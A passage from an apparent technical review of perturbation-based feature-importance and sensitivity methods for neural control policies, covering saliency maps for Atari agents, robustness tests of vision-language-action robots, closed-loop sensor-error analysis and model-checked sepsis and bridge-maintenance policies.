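The verifier shifted all eight throughput readings together, so the fairest comparison is with the sum of their LIME weights. The three largest weights alone sum to 0.199, which puts throughput second, behind the previous bit rate and ahead of the buffer. Verification gave the same order at the close decision but ranked throughput first at the invented base input. However, if the previous bit rate has to move in full steps, it requires the largest perturbation of the three at both base inputs, although LIME ranks it first.

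Part of the difference comes from the size of the shifts. The verifier's results are fractions of each feature's range, and one step from 1,850 to 1,200 kbps is 16 percent of the bit-rate range. LIME chooses its random values based on the spread of the logged data, where steps of this size are common. The previous bit rate can therefore look unimportant when shifts are measured as fractions of its range, but influential when it varies as much as it does in the logged data.

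The two methods also count different changes in the output. LIME counts any change in the six probabilities, while the verifier checks only whether a different bit rate becomes the most probable. If a shift lowers the leading bit rate's probability from 0.95 to 0.6, LIME registers a large effect, but the verifier registers none because that bit rate is still the most probable.

The LIME weights are averages over thousands of decisions, while verification covered only two, neither chosen at random. An analyst could remove this difference by computing the required perturbations at 100 decisions chosen at random from the traces. At the reported run times, this would take roughly five to eight hours for the previous bit rate, throughput and buffer.

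### Gradients and shuffling on a mobile robot

Hill, Lucet and Lenain (2020), in *A New Neural Network Feature Importance Method*, compared averaged gradients with permutation on a simulated car-like robot. The robot's steering formula has two gains, which set how strongly it corrects errors in its position and heading. A neural network adjusts these gains continuously, whereas an engineer would normally choose constant ones. The network's inputs include the robot's speed, its tracking errors, the curvature of the path and the covariance, which measures how uncertain the robot is about its position.

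For each gain k and input xⱼ, the slope ∂k/∂xⱼ was computed at every time step, and its mean and variance were taken over the run. An input with a large mean slope, positive or negative, counts as highly important. The variance helps to identify inputs whose slope changes sign during the run.

Both methods ranked the covariance first, followed by the two speed inputs (actual and target), the position error, the heading error and the curvature. The gradient method also picked out the curvature one second ahead, because its slope had a high variance. One network on one path is weak evidence for Hill and colleagues' conclusion that the methods are equivalent. In the four-feature example, the spike scores 1 by averaged gradient and 0.01 by shuffling.

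The covariance is in square metres, and expressing it in square centimetres would make its slope 10,000 times smaller. But shuffling, which doesn't depend on units, also ranked the covariance first, so the units probably don't explain its high rank. However, shuffling gives a score of zero to any input that stays constant during the run, while the gradient still shows how the network would respond to a small change in that input.

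Hill and colleagues then used the slopes to improve the steering formula without a neural network. They replaced each constant gain with

k = v·m + c

where v is the speed, m is the network's mean slope with respect to speed, and c is a constant that the engineer tunes. The table gives the score that training minimised, a combination of tracking error and steering effort in metres.

| Gains | 1.0 m/s | 1.5 m/s | 2.0 m/s |
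|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.308 | 0.336 | 0.389 |
| Set by the neural network | 0.291 | 0.325 | 0.372 |
| Adjusted for speed | 0.288 | 0.327 | 0.387 |

The new formula did about as well as the network at the two lower speeds, but at 2.0 m/s its improvement was only 0.002, compared with the network's 0.017. Part of the benefit may come from retuning. Each run had a single target speed, so the formula gave nearly constant gains after the initial acceleration, and Hill and colleagues did not test constant gains tuned separately for each speed.

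The same approach made the robot unstable when applied to the covariance, the highest-ranked input. The network's response to the covariance is strongly nonlinear, so a mean slope can show that the input matters but not how the gain should depend on it.

### Sensitivities that change over time

A single average also hides how sensitivities change during a run. In *What Is Controlling Our Control Rules?*, Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2019) tracked sensitivities over time for policies that control water releases from four large reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin. The reservoirs protect Hanoi from floods, generate electricity and supply water to farms and cities, and these aims often conflict.

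Reed Group's *Time-Varying Sensitivity Analysis*, a training page that uses the same river basin, describes the technique as local variance-based analysis plotted over time. In a simple version that ignores correlations, the contribution of input j to the variance of the release at time t is

Vⱼ(t) = (∂N/∂xⱼ)² · Var(xⱼ at time t)

Suppose a policy has a slope of 2 with respect to stored water and 0.5 with respect to inflow. In the dry season, both inputs have a standard deviation of 1, so storage accounts for 94 percent of the variance in the policy's output. In the flood season, the standard deviation of inflow rises to 10, and inflow accounts for 86 percent. The ranking reverses even though the slopes are the same. Plotting the slopes and the input variances separately would show whether a change in ranking came from the policy or from the inputs.

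Quinn and colleagues found that sensitivities differed considerably between policies, depending on how each balanced the conflicting aims. A ranking therefore applies to one policy and can't show which measurements matter for operating the reservoirs in general.

### Several methods on one industrial controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied gradients, Shapley values and direct sweeps to policies that control a factory's air compressors. The policies' inputs are the air pressure in the system, a forecast of demand and the current level of each compressor. The team trained policies for four setups, with one or three compressors and a forecast of one, three or five steps of five seconds each.

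The rankings come from absolute gradients averaged over 800 random states and absolute Shapley values averaged over 120. Pressure ranked first by both methods in every setup, and the forecast for the next step usually ranked second. The exception was the setup with three compressors and a three-step forecast, where the Shapley values ranked the level of compressor 1 above the next-step forecast, while the gradients ranked that forecast above all three compressor levels.

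Pressure's lead was larger by gradient than by Shapley value, which may be because Shapley values reflect the range of each scaled input and gradients do not. After scaling, pressure runs from about −0.3 to 0.3 and the forecast from 0 to 1. If the slopes were 4 for pressure and 1 for the forecast, pressure would lead by four to one on gradients. Moving each input across its full range, however, would change the output by about 2.4 for pressure and 1 for the forecast.

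In the sweeps, Bezold and colleagues fixed the pressure at one of five values from 7.9 to 8.3 bar and raised the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. With one compressor, the output changed smoothly. With three, it jumped at certain levels of demand, which they interpret as the policy bringing in another compressor. Averaged gradients can miss such jumps. If a steep section fills a thousandth of the state space, there is a 45 percent chance that none of 800 random states falls in it. Shapley values compare states that are far apart, so they include the effect of a jump even if no sampled state lies on it. This could be one reason for the disagreement over compressor 1.

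Both methods gave the compressor levels low scores overall. Bezold and colleagues attribute this to the control system, in which the policy sets targets and separate controllers carry them out. But they calculated Shapley values for the sum of all the compressors' outputs. An input that makes the policy shift work from one compressor to another leaves that sum unchanged and scores zero. The compressor levels are the inputs most likely to do this. Calculating Shapley values for each compressor separately and adding their absolute values would avoid the problem.

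The network also has a memory component, so its output can depend on earlier inputs. Averages over isolated random states don't measure that influence.

Bezold and colleagues treat the top rank of pressure as evidence that the policy is sensible, since pressure reflects the balance between supply and demand. When they ranked the inputs of a policy after only five rounds of training, compressor 1's level came first. They call this identification incorrect, but it may accurately describe a network that had not yet learned to use the pressure. A ranking that matches engineering knowledge is much stronger evidence that the policy is well trained than that the ranking method is accurate, because an inaccurate method could also put the most obvious input first.

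### Shapley values and simple copies of a policy

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) ranks features by mean absolute Shapley value and also trains simple models to copy the policy. It uses three training algorithms (PPO, A2C and DQN) on two Atari video games and on LunarLander, in which the policy lands a simulated spacecraft. An earlier version, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026), used the Shapley values to choose the states for training the copies, with only 36 states for the game MsPacman. ReShap drops this step and trains the copies on every state the policy visits, so a copy that plays well is not evidence that the Shapley ranking is right.

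In both Atari games, the A2C policy took the same action in every state it visited, and its Shapley values were negligible. These values are correct for the visited states, but they don't show that the network ignores its inputs. Shifting the inputs beyond those states might still change the action, and only a search for the required perturbation would find such a shift.

LunarLander has eight inputs with physical meanings, which makes it possible to compare the Shapley ranking with the coefficients of a linear copy.

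| Training algorithm | Highest mean absolute Shapley value | Largest linear coefficient | Coefficient of vertical velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Vertical velocity | Angular velocity (4.57) | −2.69 |
| A2C | Vertical velocity | Vertical velocity (−3.29) | −3.29 |
| DQN | Vertical velocity | Height (−1.19) | −0.03 |

For the DQN policy, vertical velocity has the highest Shapley value but the smallest of all eight linear coefficients. The mismatch probably arises because the linear copy predicts the number of the action, where 0 means do nothing and 1, 2 and 3 fire the left, main and right engines. This treats the main engine as halfway between the left and right ones, so effects on different engines can cancel. The linear copies also flew badly, with strongly negative returns for all three algorithms.

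The Shapley values could have a similar problem. Qian and colleagues give two formulas, one that averages the chosen actions and one that averages their probabilities. LunarLander's action numbers have no natural order, so the values are reliable only if they come from the probabilities.

Some newer tools choose the method for the user. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to answer an engineer's questions about a policy that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. When the engineer asks which measurements influenced an action, the system runs DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of Shapley values for neural networks, and explains the result in words. With GPT-4.1, the system matched 96.7 percent of questions to the right kind of analysis. That figure doesn't measure whether the rankings are accurate, and the engineer sees no second estimate to compare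 them with.

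## Experiments on policies that see images

An image gives a policy thousands of features, and changing just one rarely changes the action. The game-playing policies that Greydanus and colleagues studied, for example, receive a grayscale image of 80 by 80 pixels, or 6,400 brightness values. Researchers therefore change a region or a whole object at once, record how much the output changes, and repeat this across the image. They draw the results as a saliency map, in which the regions that affected the output more are brighter.

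Most maps use only one replacement per region, such as a blurred or black version, so the recorded deviation is a lower bound on the region's sensitivity. A region that shows little deviation might still change the action if something else replaced it.

### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues blur the area around one point and leave the rest of the image sharp:

I′ = (1 − M) · I + M · B

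Here, I is the original image, B is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is highest at the chosen point and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The multiplication is pixel by pixel. If M peaks at 1, the blurred copy supplies all of the pixel value at the chosen point, 61 percent at a distance of 5 pixels, and 14 percent at 10 pixels. In the table-tennis game Pong, a blur centred on the ball spreads it over its surroundings, so the policy gets less exact information about the ball's position. A grey square would also hide the ball, but it would add edges that the network might respond to.

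The saliency of the point is half the sum of the squared changes in the action scores:

S = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²

Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction takes 256 evaluations of the network. Because the formula squares the changes, a region that changes the scores twice as much looks four times as bright. Blurring doesn't change an evenly coloured area, so an empty patch of background gets a saliency near zero, even if a ball or an enemy appearing there would change the action.

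To check the maps against a known answer, Greydanus and colleagues trained networks to imitate an expert policy and added a few pixels at the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control networks got random values in those pixels. Both kinds played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The maps differed clearly in all three games tested, because blurring the added pixels changed the output of the networks that relied on them.

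Thirty-one students then watched videos of one network of each kind playing Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saw the videos first without maps and then with them. The share of students who said the control network had the more robust strategy rose from 35.5 percent (11 students) to 58.1 percent (18 students) after they saw the maps, while the share who named the network with the clue fell from 48.4 to 25.8 percent. No comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so a second viewing could explain part of the improvement. The planted pixels are also an easy case, since they sit apart from the game and have no legitimate use.

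Maps of ordinary play are harder to interpret. Just before a winning shot in Pong, the policy's own paddle was salient and the ball was not. Greydanus and colleagues infer that the policy exploits the game's predictable movements and needs little information about the ball from each frame. The ball may still be relevant, because the blur affects only the current frame and the network's memory retains the ball's earlier positions. Removing those would require blurring the ball over several frames.

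### Five methods on four games

*Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) compares five ways of making these maps. The agents' policies take the action with the highest Q-value, or estimated return.

| Method | Change to the image | Score for a region |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | Paints a small square black | Fall in the chosen action's Q-value |
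| Noise Sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues' method) | Blurs a small circle | Squared change in all the Q-values |
| SARFA | Paints a small circle black | Fall in the chosen action's share, discounted if the other actions change relative to one another |
| RISE | Darkens random parts of the image, many times over | Average Q-value of the chosen action when the region is visible |
| LIME | Darkens random sets of segments of similar colour | Coefficient in a linear fit |

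Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time, starting from the output layer. A map that stays the same after this can't depend on what the network learned. Over 1,000 states from each game, the maps from Occlusion Sensitivity, SARFA and RISE changed substantially. Those from Noise Sensitivity changed little when only the output layer was random, which the researchers attributed to its formula adding up the changes in all the actions. Scoring only the chosen action fixed the problem, but painting the circles black instead of blurring them did not. LIME's maps changed by two similarity measures but not by a third, which compares edges. The edges stay in place because LIME uses the same segments whatever the weights are.

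The other check tests whether the salient pixels affect the output. It starts from a black image and restores the 7,056 pixels 84 at a time, most salient first. The faster the output rises, the larger the area under its curve. Huber and colleagues recorded two outputs. The first is the chosen action's Q-value divided by its Q-value for the full image, which mostly reflects how good the state is. The second is the chosen action's advantage, its Q-value minus the average over all actions, which reflects the preference for that action. The table gives mean areas, and larger is better. The LIME results are for the version that uses the SLIC segmentation program.

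| Method | Q-value: Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders | Advantage: Pac-Man | Breakout | Frostbite | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity | 3.08 | 3.16 | 5.65 | 1.01 | 1.23 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Noise Sensitivity | 0.66 | 3.04 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SARFA | 0.83 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 0.74 | 1.70 | 0.53 | 1.22 | 0.59 |
| RISE | 1.01 | 3.39 | 2.40 | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
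| LIME (SLIC) | 2.47 | 6.12 | 3.25 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Random map | 0.53 | 2.13 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.13 |

SARFA did best on the advantage in three games, and Occlusion Sensitivity or LIME did best on the Q-value. The displayed score in Pac-Man illustrates the difference, because it indicates how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move. Huber and colleagues saw no SARFA map that marked the score, while the other methods often marked it.

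These results hold only when the test starts from a black image. When it started from random noise, a random map beat every method on the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Painting grey instead of black raised Occlusion Sensitivity's Q-value area for Pac-Man from 0.54 to 2.98 in the noise test, but lowered it from 3.08 to 0.32 in the black test, which is worse than a random map. A method therefore does well when the test removes pixels much as the method does, and this explains part of the lead that black-painting methods have in the table. Black is at least a meaningful choice in Pac-Man, because the background is black and painting an object black deletes it.

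### Changing the game instead of the pixels

People usually take a saliency map to show more than how a policy responds to blacked-out parts of an image. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) collected 46 claims that researchers had based on saliency maps of game-playing policies. Forty explained the policy's behaviour, for instance by saying that it had learned to aim at something, but only three came with any further experiment.

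Atrey and colleagues tested three such explanations with Toybox, a version of the Atari games whose state researchers can edit. They could move a wall or an enemy and let the program draw the new screen, which avoids the unnatural images that blurring produces. For each test, they made maps from gradients, from blurring, and from removing objects.

In Breakout, a good player knocks a tunnel through the bricks so that the ball bounces around behind the wall. The tunnel is often salient, which suggests that the policy aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by shifting the bricks sideways, since a policy that aims at tunnels should make the tunnel salient wherever it is. The saliency weakened when the bricks moved one way and grew when they moved the other, and moving the ball and paddle to match didn't restore the pattern. The policy's response depended on where the tunnel was, perhaps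 because most tunnels during training were in similar places.

In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. One explanation is that the policy uses the score to keep track of its route. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, or made it count down from 3,000. All four changes affected the reward, mostly because the player died early, so the policy did depend on the display. But the score's saliency hardly changed, and its changes correlated only weakly with the changes in reward (0.04 to 0.27). The saliency maps identified an input that mattered but did not show how the policy used it.

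The last explanation was that enemies become salient as they approach because the policy has learned to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues saw no consistent relation between distance and saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play. For one of the five enemies, the two had a correlation of −0.275, in the expected direction, but it shrank to −0.028 when the researchers moved that enemy themselves. The original correlation must have come from something else that varied during play.

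Atrey and colleagues chose these cases because the behaviour was interesting or well known, and they tested one policy per game, so the results don't show what share of the 46 claims is wrong. The results also don't contradict the maps as measurements, since blurring the tunnel did change the scores in that frame. The mistake was to conclude that tunnels in general have this effect.

Atrey and colleagues recommend using maps as a source of hypotheses. They suggest stating which object is salient, what the policy has supposedly learned, and what behaviour should follow, so that an experiment can disprove the claim. Greydanus and colleagues had already used a map in this way. Their weak MsPacman policy responded to the corridors of the maze but not to the ghosts, so they checked the reward and found no penalty for being caught by a ghost. The evidence for this explanation comes from the game's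 rules rather than the map.

### Cameras and speed in a driving planner

Many policies combine images with other measurements, and a simpler experiment can compare how much they rely on each. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) did this with VAD, a network that plans a car's path for the next three seconds. VAD receives images from cameras around the car and the car's own speed, acceleration and turning rate. They altered either the images or the speed in recorded drives and compared the planned path with the one the human driver took.

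| Change to the input | Mean distance from the driver's path (m) | Collisions with other road users (%) | Collisions with the kerb (%) | Object-detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 | 45.5 |
| Simulated snow | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2.82 | 36.1 |
| All cameras blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 | 0 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 | 45.5 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 | 45.5 |
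| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 | 45.5 |

These errors measure the planned path's distance from the driver's path, which can stay the same even when the planned path moves a long way, from one side of the driver's path to the other. The errors still limit how far the path could have moved, because the distance between two planned paths is at least the difference between their errors and at most the sum. Blanking all the cameras therefore moved the planned path by between 0.09 and 0.83 metres on average, while halving the speed, a single number, moved it farther, by between 2.82 and 3.56 metres.

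A planner can reasonably respond strongly to speed, since a car going half as fast covers half the distance in the same time. The response was also close to proportional, as setting the speed to zero caused about twice the error of halving it. Li and colleagues are concerned that the planner follows a wrong speed reading even when the cameras are working. A misleading image could also move the path further than a blank one.

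Li and colleagues describe planning without cameras as largely unaffected. This fits the distances better than the collisions, since collisions with other road users rose by about two-thirds and collisions with the kerb by half. The recordings also make cameras look less useful than they are, because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9 percent of them and averaging over them hides the benefit of images in turns. A network without any images, which Li and colleagues trained on the car's own motion and the driving command, came within 0.35 metres of the driver's path. When they trained a planner of their own, without speed as an input, to recognise the road layout as well, its collisions in turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 percent, while those on straight roads rose from 0.40 to 0.91 percent.

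### Objects that distract a robot arm

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and return movements for a robot. Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, use perturbation to find out which objects distract them. A language model that accepts images first lists the things in view that have nothing to do with the task. The program, called BYOVLA, then blurs each of these objects in turn, or adds noise to a region of the background, and measures the change in the planned movement:

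Δ = average over k and t of ‖aₖₜ − ãₖₜ‖

Here aₖₜ is the movement of the robot's hand at step t of plan k with the original image, and ãₖₜ is the movement at the same step with the altered image. Δ uses only the three position coordinates. If Δ reaches 2 millimetres for an object, BYOVLA erases the object before passing the image to the policy. If Δ reaches 1 millimetre for a background region, BYOVLA recolours the region.

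One of the policies, Octo, samples its plans at random, so two plans for the same image differ. If each coordinate varies with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, two independent plans are about 2.3 millimetres apart on average, which exceeds the threshold even though the image hasn't changed. Using the same random numbers for both plans removes this effect. The other policy, OpenVLA, doesn't have this problem because it always returns the same movement for the same input.

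Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67 percent of trials on a clear counter and far less often with five irrelevant objects nearby. BYOVLA restored the original rate, but erasing all the irrelevant objects did not, nor did erasing those that GradCAM, a gradient-based method, marked as important. Hancock and colleagues suggest that erasing too much makes the image look unlike the training data. OpenVLA's success rate at putting an aubergine in a pot fell from 100 to 60 percent with distractions. BYOVLA and erasing everything irrelevant each recovered 20 to 25 percentage points on this task. The evidence that measuring the deviation helps therefore comes from Octo on a single task, with 30 trials per method when the irrelevant objects were present.

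### Cameras, starting poses and instructions

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger test on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The researchers changed one kind of input at a time for ten vision-language-action models and recorded the share of tasks each model completed. The table gives success rates for two of the models and the mean drop in success rate over all ten, calculated from the paper's results.

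| Change | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0 (%) | Mean fall, ten models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | |
| Camera position and angle | 59.7 | 15.8 | 62 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 60 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 40 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 30 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 30 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 25 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 23 |

The order depends on how large each change was, and changes to a camera angle and a sentence can't be measured in the same unit. Fei and colleagues moved the camera by 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or up to twice as far away. They shifted the arm's joints by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). Smaller camera movements might have hurt performance less than rewording the instruction did.

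Pairs of perturbations tested on OpenVLA-OFT also consistently lowered the success rate more than they would if their effects were independent. For example, two independent changes that each leave 80 percent of successes intact would together leave 64 percent.

Blacking out every camera reduced success to almost zero, so these robots depend on images far more than the driving planner did. Three models that also have a wrist camera still completed 43 to 67 percent of tasks when only the main view was black.

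### Whether robots ignore the instruction

The small effect of rewording could mean that the models can handle many phrasings or that they hardly use the instruction. To distinguish these explanations, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction. OpenVLA-OFT did almost as well as before on a set of object-picking tasks, and much worse only on the set of long tasks. When they instead changed the goal to another object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell nearly to zero and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, call this pattern "modality collapse", meaning that the visual scene largely determines the action and the instruction has little influence.

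Newer models respond to some parts of the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks. They corrupted the instruction by using synonyms, using more general words ("fruit" for "apple"), reversing directions, naming an object that isn't in the scene, or deleting the text. They then ran the model on the corrupted instruction, replaced the internal values at one layer with those from a run on the correct instruction, and recorded how much the error in the predicted movement changed.

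Both models reacted strongly to missing text and especially to reversed directions, but comparatively little to general words or absent objects. A robot told to pick up something that isn't there may therefore behave much as before. Wulff and Cangelosi also tried a faster estimate based on gradients, which matched the direct measurement closely for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5.

These results are more consistent with Fei and colleagues' findings than they first appear, because Wulff and Cangelosi used the long tasks, where deleting the instruction had also hurt OpenVLA-OFT. In shorter tasks, the scene alone may indicate what to do. Wulff and Cangelosi add that their method shows whether the instruction influences the movement, but not whether the model interprets it correctly.

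Scores on LIBERO-Plus have risen quickly. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports overall scores of 84.6 percent for π0.5 and 71.4 percent for OpenVLA-OFT. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reached 87.8 percent, with 96.2 percent for changed starting poses and 91.2 percent for reworded instructions. The weakness to changed starting poses that Fei and colleagues reported in 2025 is therefore not a general limit of such models.

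The language score is harder to interpret, because a robot that ignored the instruction would also be unaffected by rewording. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites several recent studies in which policies had high success rates but made little use of instructions. A fair test needs to check, on the same scene, both that the action stays the same when only the wording changes and that it changes when the goal does.

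### From an input source to a property

Blanking a camera shows that a policy relies on its images, but the policy may use only one of an image's many properties. Fei and colleagues narrowed down the property by separating two kinds of layout change. Adding unfamiliar objects had little effect on five of the models, while moving the target object had a large effect. They conclude that the models had memorised where objects usually are. But moving the object also changes the movement required, so a robot could see the object correctly and still fail to reach it. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural* gives this alternative explanation for a weakness of its own model.

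Even a finer map shows only where a policy is sensitive, but its response also depends on the pattern of the change. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) divided one camera frame into small tiles and used gradients to calculate how strongly a robot policy responds to each. A quarter of the tiles accounted for 93 percent of the response. A separate comparison limited the change in each pixel to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Random noise raised the policy's prediction error by 66 percent and colour offsets raised it by 27 percent, but a pattern designed to leave the policy undisturbed changed the error by only 3.8 percent.

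To identify the property, an engineer has to vary one property at a time, which is easiest in a simulator. For a robot that picks up a carrot, the engineer could change the carrot's colour while keeping its shape and position, then change its shape while keeping its colour. Comparing the planned movements at the first step, before the arm has moved, would also distinguish a failure to recognise the carrot from a failure to reach it.

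## Tests in the closed loop: does a feature that moves the action also matter for the outcome?

Importance and sensitivity compare two outputs of a network for a single decision. A running controller makes thousands of decisions in a closed loop, meaning that each action affects the measurements that arrive next. Feedback can cancel the effect of a perturbation that changes the first action a lot, or amplify the effect of one that barely changes it. To find out whether a feature matters for the outcome, an analyst has to perturb it while the policy runs and measure the result, such as a room's temperature or the share of patients who survive.

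### A constant sensor error

Suppose a heating controller tries to keep a room at its target temperature. Let x be the room's distance from the target in degrees, and let b be a constant sensor error, so the sensor reports x + b. At each step, the controller changes the temperature by

u = −k(x + b)

and the next value is x′ = x + u. The error changes the action by kb, so the sensitivity of a single decision is k per degree of error.

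Substituting the action into the formula for x′ shows where the temperature ends up:

x′ = x − k(x + b) = (1 − k)x − kb

Adding b to both sides gives

x′ + b = (1 − k)(x + b)

Each step multiplies x + b by 1 − k. The loop is stable exactly when k is between 0 and 2, because this factor is then between −1 and 1. For every such k, x + b shrinks towards zero and x settles at −b, so a sensor that reads one degree too high leaves the room one degree too cold. The table starts from x = 0 with b = 1.

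| k (sensitivity of one decision) | x after 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | After 10 steps | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.27 | −0.65 | −1 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.88 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 1 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1 |
| 1.5 | −1.50 | −0.75 | −1.13 | −1.00 | −1 |

The sensitivity varies by a factor of 15, but it affects only how the room reaches its final temperature. If one policy heated two rooms, with k = 0.1 for one and k = 1 for the other, a single-decision analysis would rank the second room's thermometer far above the first room's. But a lasting one-degree fault in either thermometer would leave its room equally cold.

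Comparing logged actions would not reveal the fault either. Once the temperature settles, the faulty sensor reads zero and the controller does nothing, just as it would with a working sensor in a room at the right temperature.

The sensitivity of one decision is more informative when the error is brief. If the error lasts one step, the temperature moves by kb and then returns to the target, so k determines the size of the disturbance.

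### Errors that build up

An error that varies over time can do more damage than a constant one. With k = 1.5, the controller overcorrects, so the temperature swings from one side of the target to the other. If the error changes sign at every step, each new mistake adds to the swing. With errors of one degree, the deviation grows from 1.5 degrees to 2.25, then 2.63, and approaches 3. In general, errors of up to e degrees per step can push the temperature away from the target by up to

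ke / (1 − |1 − k|)

This equals e for any k up to 1, but 19e for k = 1.9. Raising k from 1 to 1.9 less than doubles the sensitivity of one decision but makes the worst outcome 19 times larger.

Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, found a similar effect in a neural network that balances a pole on a moving cart. They added an error of at most 0.07 degrees to the measured angle of the pole at every step. In a million steps with random errors, the pole never leaned more than about 0.07 degrees. When they used a model of the loop to design the sequence of errors, the pole leaned 0.44 degrees, because the errors excited the loop at its resonant frequency, where it swings most easily. Random errors rarely match that frequency long enough to build up such a large swing. Random simulation therefore gives only a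 lower bound on the worst outcome.

The length of the test matters too. Wang and colleagues report that many of their trained networks earned a perfect reward in training episodes but became unstable in longer runs. They changed the reward to get a more stable network for their study.

They also developed a way to prove that deviations stay within a limit. The analyst guesses a range for the measurements, and a verifier bounds the network's actions over that range. A model of the physical system then gives the range of measurements that those actions and the sensor errors can produce. If the new range fits inside the guessed one, a system that starts in the guessed range stays in it. Otherwise, the analyst tries a larger range. In the heating example with k = 0.5 and errors of up to one degree, a guess of −1 to 1 works, because the next value is at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

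For one limit on the pole's lean, this method allowed errors 5.3 times larger than a standard method that uses only a Lipschitz constant for the network did. Wang and colleagues perturbed only the pole's angle, so their results don't rank the network's inputs. An analyst could rank them by repeating the calculation for each sensor and comparing the largest deviations.

### Removing a feature while the policy runs

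A worst-case bound doesn't show how likely a bad outcome is, but a program called a probabilistic model checker can calculate this without sampling error if the environment has a finite number of states and known transition probabilities. Fixing the policy turns the environment into a Markov chain, in which the current state determines the probabilities of the next one. The program uses this chain to calculate the probability of an event such as a patient's death. The tool COOL-MC builds the chain for a trained network and can rebuild it after the analyst changes the network's inputs.

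#### Sepsis treatment

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) studied a network that chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The environment is a published model based on about 17,000 patient records. It has 716 patient states, each described by 47 features, and 25 treatments, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. The probability of survival in this model ranges from 63.3 to 87.51 percent depending on the policy, and the trained network reached the maximum.

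To test the network's behaviour, Gross shuffled one feature's values among the states and recorded where the chosen treatment changed. The fluid dose over the previous four hours was the most important feature in 93.4 percent of states. To test the outcome, Gross set all of a feature's connection weights to zero, which is equivalent to always setting that feature to zero, and recalculated survival. Removing the previous fluid dose lowered survival more than removing any other feature did. The drop can't exceed 24.2 percentage points, because no policy in this model has a survival probability below 63.3 percent.

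Here, the feature with the most influence on the action also mattered most for the outcome. Gross concludes that the network may mostly continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in patients whose condition is less closely related to their past treatment. The survival probability alone did not reveal this problem because it was already as high as possible.

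The model may make this reliance more likely. Every patient in the same state has the same 47 values, so any feature that distinguishes the states well can act as a label for the right treatment. The result is good evidence about this network, but weaker evidence about which features a network trained on individual patients would use.

#### Bridge maintenance

*COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) found less agreement between the two kinds of test in a study of bridge maintenance. The network divides a budget among three bridges over 20 years. Its inputs include the year, the year within a four-year budget cycle, and each bridge's condition on a scale from 0 to 9. The year ranked first by average absolute gradient (2.53). The condition of bridge 1 ranked third (2.09), well ahead of the conditions of bridge 2 (1.28) and bridge 3 (0.88).

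The probability that a bridge fails within 20 years was 3.55 percent. Rounding the condition of bridge 1 to one of three values barely changed this probability (3.54 percent). Replacing the year with the matching year of the last budget cycle, so that the network always received a year from 16 to 19, raised it to 7.5 percent. Gross infers that the network had learned to cut back on maintenance near the end of the 20 years because training did not penalize later failures.

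These results don't show that the condition of bridge 1 is unimportant, because the two changes differ in size. Rounding moves the condition by at most two points, while the year can move by 16. Removing the condition would make the comparison fairer. Scaling each gradient by its feature's range might also change how the year and the conditions rank.

#### Platelet orders

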